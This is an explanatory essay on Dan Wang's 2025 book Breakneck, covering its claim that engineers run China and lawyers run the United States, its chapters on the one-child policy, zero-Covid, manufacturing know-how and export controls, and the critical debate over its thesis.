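# Dan Wang's "Breakneck": what it claims about China and the United States, and how it was received

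## From annual letters to a book: Wang's argument about engineers and lawyers (2017 to August 2025)

*Breakneck: China's Quest to Engineer the Future* is a book about China and the United States by the Canadian technology analyst Dan Wang. W. W. Norton and, in Britain, Allen Lane published it in August 2025. Wang argues that engineers run China and lawyers run the United States, and that this explains much of what each country does well or badly. In his account, China builds fast, but its leaders sometimes treat people as material to be engineered, while the United States protects individuals but has great trouble building anything.

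### The letters and the seven chapters

Wang's family comes from Yunnan, in China's southwest, and emigrated to Canada when he was seven. He studied philosophy, worked in Silicon Valley, and from 2017 to 2023 was the technology analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics, an investment research firm, living in Hong Kong, Beijing and then Shanghai. According to the Hoover Institution's *Dan Wang* profile, he covered American technology restrictions and China's progress in semiconductors, clean energy and advanced manufacturing. Every year he wrote a long public letter that mixed travel with economics, and the letters became better known than most professional research on China. In 2023 he moved to the Paul Tsai China Center at Yale Law School, where he wrote much of the book, and later to the Hoover History Lab at Stanford. The lab's director, the historian Stephen Kotkin, first came across him by reading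 the letters.

Wang wrote no letter for 2024. In the book's announcement, Wang explained that he had written seven instead, all of them new, and that these are the chapters. By subject, they are:

1. The contrast between engineers and lawyers.
2. Roads, bridges and railways, with a bicycle trip through the province of Guizhou.
3. Manufacturing and technology, including "process knowledge", the know-how that workers gain by making things.
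4. The one-child policy, which was Wang's favorite chapter to write.
5. Zero-Covid, all three years of which he lived through.
6. "Fortress China", his phrase for Beijing's drive toward self-sufficiency.
7. The United States, seen partly through his parents' emigration and partly through two American engineers, the New York builder Robert Moses and the naval officer Hyman Rickover.

Wang kept the book under 300 pages and wrote mostly about things he had seen himself, so it has no chapter on Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs in large numbers. When Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, asked him about the omission, Wang answered that he had never been there and that people in Beijing had discouraged him from trying.

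### Two similar peoples, two different elites

In *Empire of Engineers*, an authorized extract, Wang (2025) describes Americans and Chinese as pragmatic, materialistic, fond of shortcuts and easily awed by enormous projects. If the two peoples are so alike, national character cannot explain why their governments behave so differently. Wang thinks the labels "capitalist" and "socialist" do not explain it either, because capitalist America regulates heavily and redistributes a fair amount, while socialist China taxes lightly, offers thin welfare and detains union organizers. He looks instead at who governs and how their training has taught them to approach problems.

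Wang calls China an *engineering state*, whose leaders try to solve both physical and social problems by building, directing or shutting things off. He calls the United States a *lawyerly society*, in which an elite trained in law relies on procedure and litigation that block good projects as well as bad ones.

Wang supports his claim about China with the backgrounds of its leaders. Deng Xiaoping promoted engineers through the 1980s and 1990s as a corrective to Mao Zedong, whom Wang calls a poet and a romantic as well as a warlord. By 2002, all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, had trained as engineers. Hu Jintao, the party's general secretary, had spent a decade building dams. Xi Jinping studied chemical engineering, and when his third term began in 2022 he brought executives from the aerospace and weapons industries into the wider, 24-member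 Politburo. Wang compares this to the head of Boeing governing Alaska and the head of Lockheed Martin running the Department of Energy. He grants that people can reasonably dispute whether Xi, who also holds a doctorate in Marxist economics, is an engineer like Hu.

At the Hoover Institution's book talk on *Breakneck* (2025), Wang gave figures to support his argument about America. Thirteen of the first 16 presidents were lawyers, and five of the last ten went to law school. So did 48 senators, while he believed only one senator had any scientific or technical training. He also said that every Democratic presidential nominee from 1980 to 2024 had gone to law school. This is true from Walter Mondale in 1984 onward, but Jimmy Carter, the 1980 nominee, was a Naval Academy graduate who never studied law. Donald Trump did not study law either, but Wang counts him as a product of the lawyerly society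 because lawsuits have been central to his career.

Since so many early presidents were lawyers while the country was digging canals and laying railways, legal training alone cannot explain why it later found building so hard. Wang argues that the lawyers changed. In the nineteenth century they raised bonds for railway tycoons and helped them acquire land, and from then until the middle of the twentieth century the United States was something close to an engineering state itself. In the 1960s Americans turned against pesticide spraying, dams and the demolition of dense city neighborhoods, and Wang thinks they were right to. But a new generation from the elite law schools then devoted itself to litigation and regulation, and has gone on stopping projects since. His explanation therefore depends more on lawyers' habits, which are harder to count, than on their degrees.

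Wang calls the contrast a framework drawn from his own years in China and does not present it as a complete theory. He told the Hoover audience that people also have to understand the country as an autocracy.

### What the engineers built, and what it cost

In the summer of 2021, feeling cooped up in Shanghai, Wang cycled with two friends from Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, to Chongqing. They covered nearly 400 miles in five days, as Wang (2025) recounts in another extract. Guizhou is China's fourth-poorest province. The Wire China's *Cycling into China's Future* (2025), which introduced the extract, puts Guizhou's yearly income per head at $8,000, about the level of Botswana. Yet Wang found better infrastructure there than in New York or California, with excellent roads, high-speed rail, and about 45 of the world's tallest bridges.

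By Wang's count, since 1980 China has built highways twice the length of the American system and a high-speed rail network 20 times as extensive as Japan's. It has almost as much solar and wind capacity as the rest of the world combined. His rule of thumb is that China makes between a third and a half of nearly any manufactured product.

These are all measures of quantity, and a long road may still be a bad investment. Wang concedes that many of Guizhou's bridges carry little traffic, that the governments that paid for them can barely service the debt, that the concrete is carbon-intensive, and that the Three Gorges Dam displaced close to a million people. He still favors building, partly for a political reason. A villager who has gained a bridge to the market, or a Shanghai resident who has gained a subway station, has grounds to expect that the next decade will be better than the last,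 and the Communist Party gets credit for it. He contrasts this with San Francisco, where change on one's block may amount to a slightly better café.

Wang extends this argument to economic policy, where the results were worse. In 2021 Beijing decided that property developers owed too much and cut off their credit so abruptly that homebuyers lost confidence, beginning a long slump. Around the same time it cracked down on consumer internet companies, including the ride-hailing firm Didi and the payments firm Ant Financial, to push talent and money toward semiconductors and aviation. The campaign erased about a trillion dollars in company value within months. Wang thinks the worries behind both moves were reasonable. But the leadership treated the economy like a machine it could adjust, and took years to see how badly it had frightened entrepreneurs and investors.

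### The one-child policy

Wang describes the book's central subject as what happens when the state moves from physical engineering to *social engineering*, the attempt to reshape a population by command. His main case is the one-child policy, which the central government ordered in 1980.

As Wang tells it, Deng's leadership feared that population growth would cancel out any economic gains. Song Jian, a mathematically gifted missile scientist with a background in cybernetics (the theory of control systems), proposed a solution. He extended the population trend to forecast 4.5 billion people, assuming that women would go on having children at the same rate. Gill's (2025) review of the book, *Engineering China's future*, says the forecast was for the middle of this century; a commercial study guide, SuperSummary's *Breakneck*, gives 2080, which fits the horizon of Song's other projections. Skeptics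 of a one-child rule worked with abacuses and pocket calculators, while Song had a computer that drew clean curves on graph paper. In Wang's account, he assured the leaders that they could steer a population as firmly as a missile, and they believed him.

Wang calls the enforcement of the one-child policy a campaign of rural terror against women. He cites official statistics of more than 300 million abortions over the policy's 35 years, along with the sterilization of about 100 million women and 25 million men. The abortion figure includes both voluntary and forced abortions, but officials used coercion on a vast scale. Families abandoned infant girls or let them die, and parents in the United States adopted about 120,000 Chinese girls.

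Wang's account of Song's role closely resembles that of the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh. Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, traced how Song reworked the Club of Rome's models of resource limits between 1978 and 1980 and persuaded China's leaders that a one-child rule for virtually everyone was the only solution. The University of California Press summary of her later book, *Just One Child*, goes further, describing a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacking" population policy. That version also appears in The Spectator's review of *Breakneck*, *Is China riding for a fall?*, which says missile scientists dreamed up the policy.

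Demographers give Song a later role. Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, found that the leadership was already considering a one-child rule in 1978, and that Song's projections supplied a scientific-looking rationale from 1979 on. They were responding to other writers and cite Greenhalgh's book with approval, but they give the politician Chen Muhua a critical role and caution that the record of the decision is still unclear. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) likewise states that Chen proposed the policy in 1979, with Deng's endorsement, a year before Song's public warning. Wang Feng, Cai and Gu (2013), in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, concluded that the idea came from party leaders and that scientists provided the supporting evidence. The political scientist Tyrene White (2016), in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*,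 is closer to Greenhalgh and credits the scientists with persuading Deng. The safest reading is that Song helped win support for the strictest version of a policy that politicians already wanted. Dan Wang's claim that Song "convinced" them is too strong if it means that Song gave them the idea.

A larger problem is that the coercion began a decade before the one-child policy did. Whyte and colleagues report that under a 1970s campaign known as "later, longer, fewer", birth-planning workers tracked women's menstrual cycles, pressed those with unauthorized pregnancies to abort, and threatened to deny household registration to babies born over quota. Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the decade's end, which was at least 70 percent of the total decline up to 2015. Wang reports the same drop, and it makes the policy look worse, since most of the decline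 had already happened. After 1980 fertility rebounded and then fluctuated for most of the decade, even though the state carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilizations in 1983 alone.

The government's claim to have averted 400 million births rests on a straight-line projection much like Song's. Its researchers extended the slow fall in birth rates between 1950 and 1970 to 1998 and credited the program with the gap between that line and actual births, which came to 338 million since 1970. Officials later moved the starting date to 1980 and raised the total. Whyte and colleagues compared the projection with 16 countries that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970, and where rates mostly fell without compulsion. By 1998 those countries averaged about 22 births per thousand people, while the official projection put China at 28. Wang told Schneider that the number of averted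 births remains in dispute, which is fair. The demographer Daniel Goodkind is among those who think the critics have overcorrected. In *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* (2019), he argues that a rival estimate understates the effect of birth limits because of its choice of comparison countries.

The one-child policy only partly supports Wang's thesis. It is strong evidence that China's rulers treat people as aggregates, but weaker evidence that engineering degrees are the reason, because the revolutionaries who ran the planned economy already did the same. Mao, whom Wang describes as a poet, suggested in 1957 that the state plan births as it planned cloth and steel, and he was still in charge when compulsion began. Most of the engineers Deng promoted reached the top afterward. White describes how, by the early 1970s, local officials who already had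 quotas for grain and steel were receiving quotas for babies.

### Zero-Covid

Wang sees zero-Covid as a second case of the same thinking, and points out that both policies have their target in their name. The first phase impressed him. The state built hospitals very quickly, and for a time life in China was more normal than in most countries. But in the spring of 2022, the authorities confined 25 million people in Shanghai to their apartment compounds for eight weeks or more. Food ran short for about two weeks, and some parents went hungry so that their children could eat. Wang first read a headline in the state newspaper *China Daily*, "Shanghai Has No Plans for City Lockdown", as a denial that a lockdown was coming, and later as an accurate statement that the city had not prepared for one.

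The policy ended in December 2022 without an announcement. According to Gill's summary, Wang thinks the virus had overrun Beijing after other cities, exhausted and short of money, had loosened their controls. Officials who had called Covid a mortal threat now treated it as a minor illness. The state has also reversed its policy on births, and now asks for three children after once punishing couples for having a second. Wang regards such reversals as typical of engineers. The aftermath, though, is better explained by ordinary autocratic politics. Li Qiang, the Shanghai leader who had carried out the lockdown, became premier, which Schneider, in a discussion with Wang, attributed to Li's loyalty to Xi.

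### What each country should learn

At the Hoover Institution, Wang said he would like the United States to be 20 percent more engineering and China 50 percent more lawyerly. The larger figure reflects his greater concern about China. The country has plenty of statutes, and Xi has made "rule by law" a signature cause, but people cannot sue the party itself, and courts have wide discretion to make a challenge disappear. Wang wants Chinese people to be able to refuse the state's designs on their bodies, speech and minds, but he doubts that Beijing will allow this soon. Imperial examinations tied intellectuals to the throne for well over a thousand years, and he finds few traditions in Chinese political thought aimed at restraining a ruler. In the meantime, people get by through foot-dragging, feigned ignorance and arguing back.

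Wang complains that the United States works well mainly for the rich, who can buy their way around expensive housing and bad transit. He likes to cite train timetables. New trains on the Acela line between New York and Washington were due to take 11 minutes longer than the ones they replaced. The trip from New York to New Haven was slightly quicker in 1914 than it is now, though he allows that today's trains are safer and make more stops. New subway lines in New York cost about $2 billion a mile, far more than in Europe.

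Wang wants the United States to fix this without copying China. He writes that matching the construction costs of France, Japan or Spain would be enough. All three are democracies with working courts, so on his own evidence a country can build at reasonable cost without an authoritarian government. He still wants Americans to study how China has provided mass transit and plentiful housing.

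## What the book says about manufacturing, chips and self-reliance (August 2025)

Wang thinks Americans have forgotten both how to build railways and how to make things. In the chapter "Tech Power", he argues that the United States lost much of its manufacturing skill when companies moved production to China, and that Chinese workers used what they learned to build new industries.

### Process knowledge

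Wang had held this view for years. In *How Technology Grows* (2018), an essay on his website, he divided technology into tools, written instructions and process knowledge, and compared them to what a cook needs. Someone who has never cooked can ruin a dish despite good pans and a detailed recipe, because practice teaches things the recipe leaves out. In a chip factory, process knowledge includes how to store wafers and how much electric current to use at each stage. A company can buy the machines, but it still needs people who know how to run them.

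In the book, Wang illustrates this with Japan's Ise Grand Shrine and the US hydrogen bomb. According to SuperSummary's study guide, builders have torn down and rebuilt the shrine every 20 years since 690, so that each generation can teach the next. (They stopped for more than a century during Japan's civil wars.) The US government, by contrast, forgot how to make Fogbank, a classified material for its hydrogen bombs, and the National Nuclear Security Administration spent $69 million relearning the process. Wang had already written about Fogbank in his 2019 letter.

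In his letter, Wang attributed the loss to the retirement of the experts, while the study guide attributes it to poor documentation. If better notes could have prevented the loss, Fogbank is an example of bad record-keeping rather than of knowledge that can't be written down. Both probably played a part, since experienced workers can make up for thin records until they leave.

Arnold Kling's review for Econlib traces the idea of process knowledge to Kenneth Arrow's work on learning by doing and to Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that where a trade has settled in one place, its mysteries are "in the air". Wang calls the people who share such knowledge "communities of engineering practice", a phrase he borrowed from the economist Brad DeLong. Wang's own contribution is to treat process knowledge as a major reason why industrial power has moved from the United States to China.

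### What Shenzhen learned

Wang's main example is Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, which Deng opened to capitalist experiments in 1980. The British politician Neil O'Brien quotes long passages on the city in *"Breakneck" Is Fantastic*. Its population grew from 300,000 in 1980 to 18 million in 2020. Foxconn, the contract manufacturer that assembles most iPhones, has a 500-acre campus there where 300,000 people work at the yearly peak. When Apple needed nearly 9,000 industrial engineers for early iPhone production, its analysts expected hiring them to take nine months in the United States, but it took two weeks in China.

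People in Shenzhen carried what they had learned from one firm to the next. Someone might work at an iPhone plant one year, join a rival phone maker the next, and then start a drone company. They could also find nearly every component at stalls in the Huaqiangbei electronics market. Chinese firms moved from assembling iPhones to making acoustic parts, charging modules and battery packs for them, and the firms' share of the phone's value rose from 4 percent in 2007 to 25 percent in 2017. According to DeLong's notes on a conversation about the book between Wang, the economics writer Noah Smith and the investor James Cham, such informal networks spread more know-how than joint ventures did.

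Shenzhen also had plenty of cheap labor. Workers slept up to six to a room, and in 2010 more than a dozen attempted suicide by jumping from Foxconn buildings. As Foxconn expanded inland, local officials competed to find it workers. Wang cites a Financial Times report that in 2017 a school required up to 3,000 high school students to work on assembly lines, some for 11 hours a day, to receive their diplomas. Process knowledge helps explain why Apple stayed in China, but Foxconn also relied on such recruitment to fill its lines every autumn.

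In other industries, foreign companies supplied the tools or the competition. Bell Labs in New Jersey invented the first solar cell, and German firms built the machines for producing them. Chinese companies bought the machines, competed fiercely to use them efficiently, and by the mid-2010s could make the machines as well. In 2018 Beijing let Tesla own a Shanghai car plant outright. Chinese business people called this the "catfish effect", after the idea that a catfish makes the fish around it swim faster. Wang notes that profits at BYD, a leading Chinese maker of electric cars, fell 42 percent in 2019 and reached a record in 2023. But Tesla's Shanghai plant delivered its first cars only at the end of 2019, and Beijing had cut electric-car subsidies that summer, so the plant can have caused little of the drop in BYD's profits that year.

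In an earlier interview with Smith, published on Noahpinion as *Dan Wang, China specialist*, Wang said that China was strongest where the science was mature and the hard part was production, as with batteries, and still fairly weak in newer fields, such as mRNA vaccines.

### What the United States lost

The United States had about 17 million manufacturing workers in 2000 and 11 million in 2010. Wang blames part of the fall on offshoring to China and thinks American elites were far too relaxed about it. Investors preferred businesses that needed little capital, such as social media and chip design, and officials did not see that when a factory closes, its know-how goes too. On Freakonomics Radio in 2025, he said that losing television production to Japan in the 1980s had made other consumer electronics harder to master. He thinks the drone industry could quite likely have grown up in the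 Midwest if Apple had worked with a manufacturer there instead of in Shenzhen.

This is plausible but hard to prove. By Wang's 2018 figures, there were still 14 million manufacturing jobs in 2008, so much of the drop came during the recession that followed. He also admits in the book that it is hard to link the loss of television factories directly to the recent troubles of Boeing and Intel.

Intel is an awkward example. In 2018 Wang named it, with TSMC and Samsung, as one of the firms most responsible for progress in chips, and he called semiconductors an exception to American industrial decline. Intel fell behind even though it kept its factories. In his October 2025 talk at the Hoover Institution, Wang attributed the problems of Intel, Boeing and the Detroit carmakers mostly to their own strategic mistakes.

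### Deep infrastructure, and a tale of two cars

A week before the book came out, Wang published a companion essay in Foreign Affairs with Arthur Kroeber, the founder of Gavekal Dragonomics, his former employer. In *The Real China Model*, Wang and Kroeber (2025) argue that subsidies and copying explain only part of China's success. The state also built what they call *deep infrastructure*, the physical systems and human expertise that all industries can draw on. It has four parts:

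- **Transport:** roads, railways and ports that move goods quickly.
- **Data networks:** a fast, censored internet on which firms such as ByteDance and Tencent grew up.
- **Electricity:** China generates more than the United States and the European Union combined. Electricity supplies nearly 30 percent of its energy use, against 22 percent in the United States.
- **Process knowledge:** the experience of an industrial workforce of more than 70 million. (In the book, Wang counts over 100 million manufacturing workers, presumably on a broader definition.)

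Wang and Kroeber use electric cars as their example. Apple began considering one in 2014, when it was worth $600 billion, and gave up in 2024. Xiaomi, a Chinese company known for phones and rice cookers, was worth $80 billion in 2021, when its founder, Lei Jun, promised to invest $10 billion in cars. Xiaomi was selling cars by 2024, and in June 2025 one of them set an electric-vehicle record at the Nürburgring, a difficult German racetrack. Wang and Kroeber argue that Xiaomi could rely on battery partners, an electronics supply chain and experienced workers, while Apple had nothing similar in the United States.

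The comparison covers only one pair of companies. Apple spent years on the harder goal of a self-driving car, and Wang told the Hoover audience that the company had also lacked perseverance. Weak American supply chains may have made Apple's task harder but not impossible, since Tesla had built a large electric-car business in California before it opened a plant in China.

Wang and Kroeber openly acknowledge the Chinese model's problems. Solar companies compete for tiny profits, too many carmakers sell similar cars, and falling prices discourage firms from hiring. Wang roughly estimated at Hoover that half of China's economy is dysfunctional and 5 percent is doing spectacularly well. He worries about the 5 percent because it includes electric vehicles and industrial robots, and could put many more Western factories out of business.

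### Farrell's objection

Wang and Kroeber want the United States to invest in its own deep infrastructure, starting with electricity. They think large projects would create some of the process knowledge the country lacks, and that immigrants could bring more. Henry Farrell, a political scientist and friend of Wang's, doubts that building on this scale would be enough. In his review for Programmable Mutter, he calls process knowledge the book's biggest lesson, more important than anything it taught him about China or the United States.

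Farrell knew the subject from his doctoral research in the late 1990s, when he interviewed small manufacturers of packaging machinery around Bologna. One told him how hard it was to make a machine that could reliably staple the thread to a tea bag. Most of the founders had learned their trade in someone else's company, seen a way to improve a product, and started their own. Local institutions and social norms, some of them built by Italy's political parties, helped hold these networks of small firms together.

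Farrell argues that big projects can give people a reason to acquire process knowledge, but they cannot supply the institutions and norms that sustain it. He would study places that developed it without an engineering state, such as early Silicon Valley, the Italian industrial districts, and Germany, where government and employers train workers together. He concedes that none of these works as it used to. Even in the 1990s, Bologna's entrepreneurs were complaining that young people wanted university courses in media relations instead of apprenticeships.

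Farrell objects more to Wang's remedy than to his diagnosis, and Wang has no full answer. In 2018 Wang recommended Germany as a model, impressed that older workers there felt a duty to teach younger ones, but by October 2025 he was describing it as a country losing its industry. American Affairs' review, *The Engineering State*, proposes larger tax credits for manufacturers in designated zones, and mentions an industrial park in Zheng'an that makes one in seven of the world's guitars. Tax credits might well bring companies together, but they would still have to train people who may leave for a competitor.

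### Fortress China and the internet crackdown

Xi Jinping does not intend to let China follow the American path, and has said that it must "never deindustrialize". The five-year plan of 2021 called for manufacturing to keep its share of the economy, which is 28 percent, against about 10 percent in the United States. Xi wants to keep every kind of industry, from cheap clothing to advanced electronics. Electric cars fit the same policy because China can charge them with power from domestic coal instead of importing oil from the Middle East.

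The crackdown on internet companies, which began in late 2020, was partly an attempt to steer talent and money in this direction. According to DeLong's notes, the leadership was confident after containing Covid and worried about how much private platforms influenced what people saw, thought and bought. The crackdown hit online tutoring companies as well as Didi and Ant. Xi also disdained what he called the "fictitious economy", and Wang said at Hoover that Xi wanted to move able graduates out of cryptocurrencies.

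By Wang and Kroeber's count, the Chinese state has given chipmakers more than $100 billion in direct support since 2014. Some projects were frauds, and since 2022 courts have jailed more than a dozen senior figures in the industry for corruption. Services employ about 60 percent of urban workers and have provided all of China's net job growth in the past decade. The government weakened this source of jobs by squeezing internet firms, finance and education.

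Entrepreneurs also learned that success could make them targets. Wang and Kroeber write that the state humiliated Jack Ma of Alibaba and Zhang Yiming of ByteDance. Wang told the Hoover audience that Beijing capped finance salaries at about $300,000 in 2024, and that some people had to return pay they had already received.

Much of the chapter "Fortress China" is about people who left China. Wang visited young Chinese in Chiang Mai, Thailand, including tech workers who had lost their jobs in the crackdown. One told him, in a line Schneider quotes, that China felt like a space where "the ceiling keeps getting lower". According to SuperSummary's account of the book, an estimated 15,000 millionaires emigrated in 2024, and US officials caught 38,000 Chinese nationals at the southwestern border that year, up from 450 in 2021. The 2021 figure is unusually low because Covid controls made it hard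 to leave China. Wang concludes that China will succeed at many things, but that the party's distrust of its own people limits what they can achieve.

### The argument over export controls

While Beijing pursued self-reliance, Washington restricted what China could buy. The first Trump administration cut off the telecoms company ZTE and the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in 2018. It then sanctioned Huawei, which makes phones and network equipment, in 2019 and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in 2020. The Biden administration went much further in October 2022. It banned sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, restricted Americans from helping Chinese chipmakers, and extended the rules to foreign products made with American technology, according to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*.

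Wang thinks the controls backfired. According to Farrell, Wang criticizes both administrations in the book for believing they could strangle China, when they provoked its companies to "break free of American restrictions". The Chinese state already wanted a domestic chip industry, but companies like Huawei had little reason to use worse Chinese chips until the controls restricted their access to American ones.

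In their essay, Wang and Kroeber support this with examples of companies. ZTE and Fujian Jinhua nearly collapsed, but stronger firms recovered. Huawei spent billions replacing American chips, and by 2024 its revenue was back to its 2019 level. SMIC doubled its revenue after 2020 and learned to make seven-nanometer chips, which had seemed unlikely under sanctions. They also cite DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose reasoning model only a few Silicon Valley firms could match. But DeepSeek is a poor example of replacing American technology, because it trained its best-known models on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

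Defenders of the controls mostly hoped to slow China down. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called them "a new strategic asset" that could hurt adversaries and eventually weaken them on the battlefield, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). He favored a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few important technologies. Dallas (2024), in *Rethinking Export Controls*, traces the strategy to the assumption that American dominance in a few specialized areas gives Washington leverage over China's military development. A chapter in the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) weighs restricting tools and subsystems instead of finished products. This could hurt American and allied firms, and even slow progress in chips worldwide, but it might help deter a far more damaging war.

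Defenders of the export controls can draw one of their best arguments from Wang's own theory of process knowledge. In solar power, Chinese companies began by buying German machines and learned by using them. Controls on chipmaking tools block that first step, and the limits on American personnel keep out people with experience. If process knowledge is as hard to write down as Wang says, Chinese firms should need many years to develop it alone.

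The recovery of Huawei and SMIC therefore counts mainly against the many people who expected US controls to cripple the two companies quickly. Newspapers called the Huawei sanctions a "lethal blow", and in 2021 the host of ITIF's podcast *Assessing Chinese Industrial Policy and the Impact of US Export Controls* told Wang that Washington was trying to put Huawei out of business. But Huawei needed five years to regain its old revenue, and TSMC had been mass-producing seven-nanometer chips since 2018. Wang makes a good case that the controls gave Chinese firms a strong reason to replace American technology, but it is much harder to know whether those firms are further ahead than they would have been without the controls.

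### Software and AI

None of the book's seven chapters is about AI. Wang mentions it when he describes Guizhou's enormous data centers, but he is more interested in the physical economy. Farrell reports that Wang asks whether a country would rather lead in software or hardware if the United States and China fought, and answers that algorithms alone "don't win battles".

Wang had good reasons to worry about American manufacturing. He told the Hoover audience that every class of US naval ship under construction was behind schedule, and that the United States was struggling to replace the munitions it had sent to Ukraine. When China held back rare-earth magnets during the 2025 trade war, Ford had to stop a production line in Chicago within weeks.

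In August 2025, Wang and Kroeber still counted AI and software among America's advantages. They estimated that Chinese language models were at most six months behind the American leaders, and thought cheap electricity would help China close the gap. The designers of the 2022 chip rules had made a different bet from Wang's by singling out the chips that companies use to train advanced AI. His remark about battles is true but incomplete, since a strong lead in AI could also help a country design and produce better weapons. Wang did not discuss AI at length until his letter of January 2026.

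## Reviews, lists and the dispute over the central contrast (August 2025 to late 2026)

*Breakneck* was unusually successful for a book about China. On Apple Books, Norton describes it as a New York Times bestseller and one of the best books of 2025 according to The New Yorker, NPR and the Financial Times. It was also one of six books shortlisted for the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award. Andrew Hill, the prize's organizer, said in an interview for *The Best Business Books of 2025* (Roell, 2025) that the prize had drawn more than 500 entries. The winner was Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine*, about the chipmaker Nvidia.

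China specialists liked the book too. China Books Review's *Best China Books of 2025* (2025) counted 655 English-language books on greater China that year and put *Breakneck* among its ten nonfiction picks. In *The essential China reading list*, Browne (2025) asked 51 specialists to name the year's best China book, and *Breakneck* came second to Patrick McGee's *Apple in China*. *Breakneck* did not make the five-book nonfiction shortlist for the Baifang Schell prize, according to China Books Review's *2025 Book Prize* (2026). The prize went to Barbara Demick's *Daughters of the Bamboo Grove*, about twins separated as infants under the one-child policy. Penguin lists a British paperback for 2026, and Bell Bookshop gives the date as 2 July.

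### What reviewers agreed on

Reviewers on the left and the right praised much the same parts of the book. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, admired the bicycle trip through Guizhou, the social media posts Wang collected during the Covid lockdowns, and his account of his family in the Cultural Revolution. On the progressive side, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project called the book partly "an ethnography of a government" in The Sling's *On the Optimal Ratio of Engineers to Lawyers* (2025) and found the one-child chapter chilling. Noah Smith, who had advised Wang in 2016 to move to China, wrote in Noahpinion's *Book Review* that the chapters on social engineering were eye-opening and explain why the title is a pun. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wrote in the IMF's magazine, F&D (2026), that Wang was "unsparing but not ungenerous" about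 what the engineers had done.

They also agreed that the book is weakest on the United States. Gyauch-Lewis called Wang's explanation of the lawyerly society "paper thin" compared with his portrait of China, and City Journal asked whether he knew America at all. Justin Duke, a software engineer who admires Wang's annual letters, was harsher. He concluded on his blog that *Breakneck* was "not a good book", because Wang used the thesis to tie his stories together without ever testing it, and because Duke had already seen most of the stories on Twitter.

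*Learn to Love Engineers*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, pointed out that the book has no charts and suggested that Wang may have wanted it to stay relevant after current data went out of date. His critics supplied data that was hard to reconcile with his thesis.

### The lawyers who built America

Lawyers were already governing the United States when it built much of what Wang admires. The Sling points out that work on the transcontinental railroad began under Abraham Lincoln, a lawyer, and that Franklin Roosevelt, whom it considers the greatest builder among presidents, was also a lawyer. Smith adds that from the 1920s to the 1960s the United States dominated world manufacturing about as thoroughly as China does now, with a much smaller share of the world's population.

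By some measures, American government has become less lawyerly since then. Jonathon Sine, a China analyst whose essay "Litigation Nation, Engineering Empire" Duke quotes at length, reports that the share of lawyers in Congress has fallen over several decades to 34 percent. Wang counts five law-school graduates among the last ten presidents, while The Sling counts three among the last eight. Both are right, because Wang's count goes back to include Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, who both had law degrees.

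Wang answers that the lawyers themselves changed in the 1960s. He relies on Paul Sabin's *Public Citizens*, which describes how Ralph Nader and others on the New Left sued the government for progressive ends. His answer is reasonable, and it covers the Second World War, which Duke complains that Wang never addresses. But if lawyers built the railways in one century and blocked them in the next, their training can't be the reason for the change.

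The number of lawyers does not settle the dispute either. Smith notes that lawyers per head rose enormously in the United States between 1970 and 2020, which fits Wang's timing. But The Sling observes that Israel, Italy, Brazil and the Dominican Republic all rank above the United States on this measure, which Wang uses at one point. Countries also count lawyers differently. France leaves out judges and prosecutors, so comparisons with it exaggerate the American figure.

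### Japan's law graduates

Japan is harder for Wang to explain. Smith points out that law graduates have traditionally filled its powerful economic bureaucracy, yet Japan has always invested more than the United States and kept a larger share of its economy in manufacturing. Japanese officials make policy mostly by administrative decision, while Americans make much of theirs through lawsuits and court rulings. Smith thinks a Japanese law degree does not teach officials to see obstruction as their job.

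Duke writes that the book has no reply to the Japanese case, which is awkward because Wang names Japan as a country whose construction costs Americans should aim to match. A defender could say that Wang is talking about litigation, which is much less common in Japan. That would preserve his argument about America, but it would mean giving up the idea that a leader's degree is a good guide to how a country behaves.

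Americans once drew the same contrast with Japan. The Project Syndicate essay *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise* (2025) recalls that 40 years earlier, commentators worried that America was stuck in lawsuits while Japan's best minds solved problems. These commentators envied Japan's officials, many of whom had studied law.

Clark Aoqi Wu takes this history as a warning in *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'*, an essay for the Made in China Journal. Japan's asset bubble burst, its growth stalled, and the institutions Americans had praised began to look like constraints. Wu also cites the "missile gap" of 1960, when John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union pull ahead, though the Soviets had fewer missiles. n+1's *Sinophobic Sinophilia* (2026) also discusses how American views of China reflect American worries. But past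 false alarms do not show that this one is false, and China already makes far more goods than Japan ever did. Wang does not predict that China will overtake the United States in everything.

### How many engineers run China?

Sine also checked the Chinese half of the contrast, by compiling the degrees of everyone in the Politburo since 2002. The share with undergraduate engineering degrees was:

| Year | Politburo members with engineering degrees |
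|---|---|
| 2002 | 70% |
| 2017 | 20% |
| 2022 | 33% |

According to Sine, Wang skips the fall and goes straight to the aerospace executives Xi promoted in 2022. The recent rise amounts to roughly three more engineers in a body of about 25 people. Wu thinks Xi promoted them more out of concern for national security than out of any general preference for technical people. Smith is closer to Wang here, and believes Xi is deliberately putting engineers in charge because he wants China to dominate manufacturing.

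Wang's two main examples of social engineering both date from periods when engineers were a minority among China's leaders, which is a bigger problem for his argument than the totals. The one-child policy began before most of Deng's engineers had reached the top. The Politburo that ran zero-Covid, including the Shanghai lockdown of 2022, took office in 2017, and one in five of its members was an engineer.

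Wang could reply that Xi matters more than the rest of the Politburo put together. But in *How China Engineered the Next Century*, a review for The Nation, Hu (2025) doubts that Xi counts as an engineer and calls him an apparatchik. Xi's time at Tsinghua University had more to do with applied Marxism than with chemistry, and he went straight from there into the bureaucracy, first as a military aide and then in a series of local government posts. Wang concedes that Xi's case is debatable.

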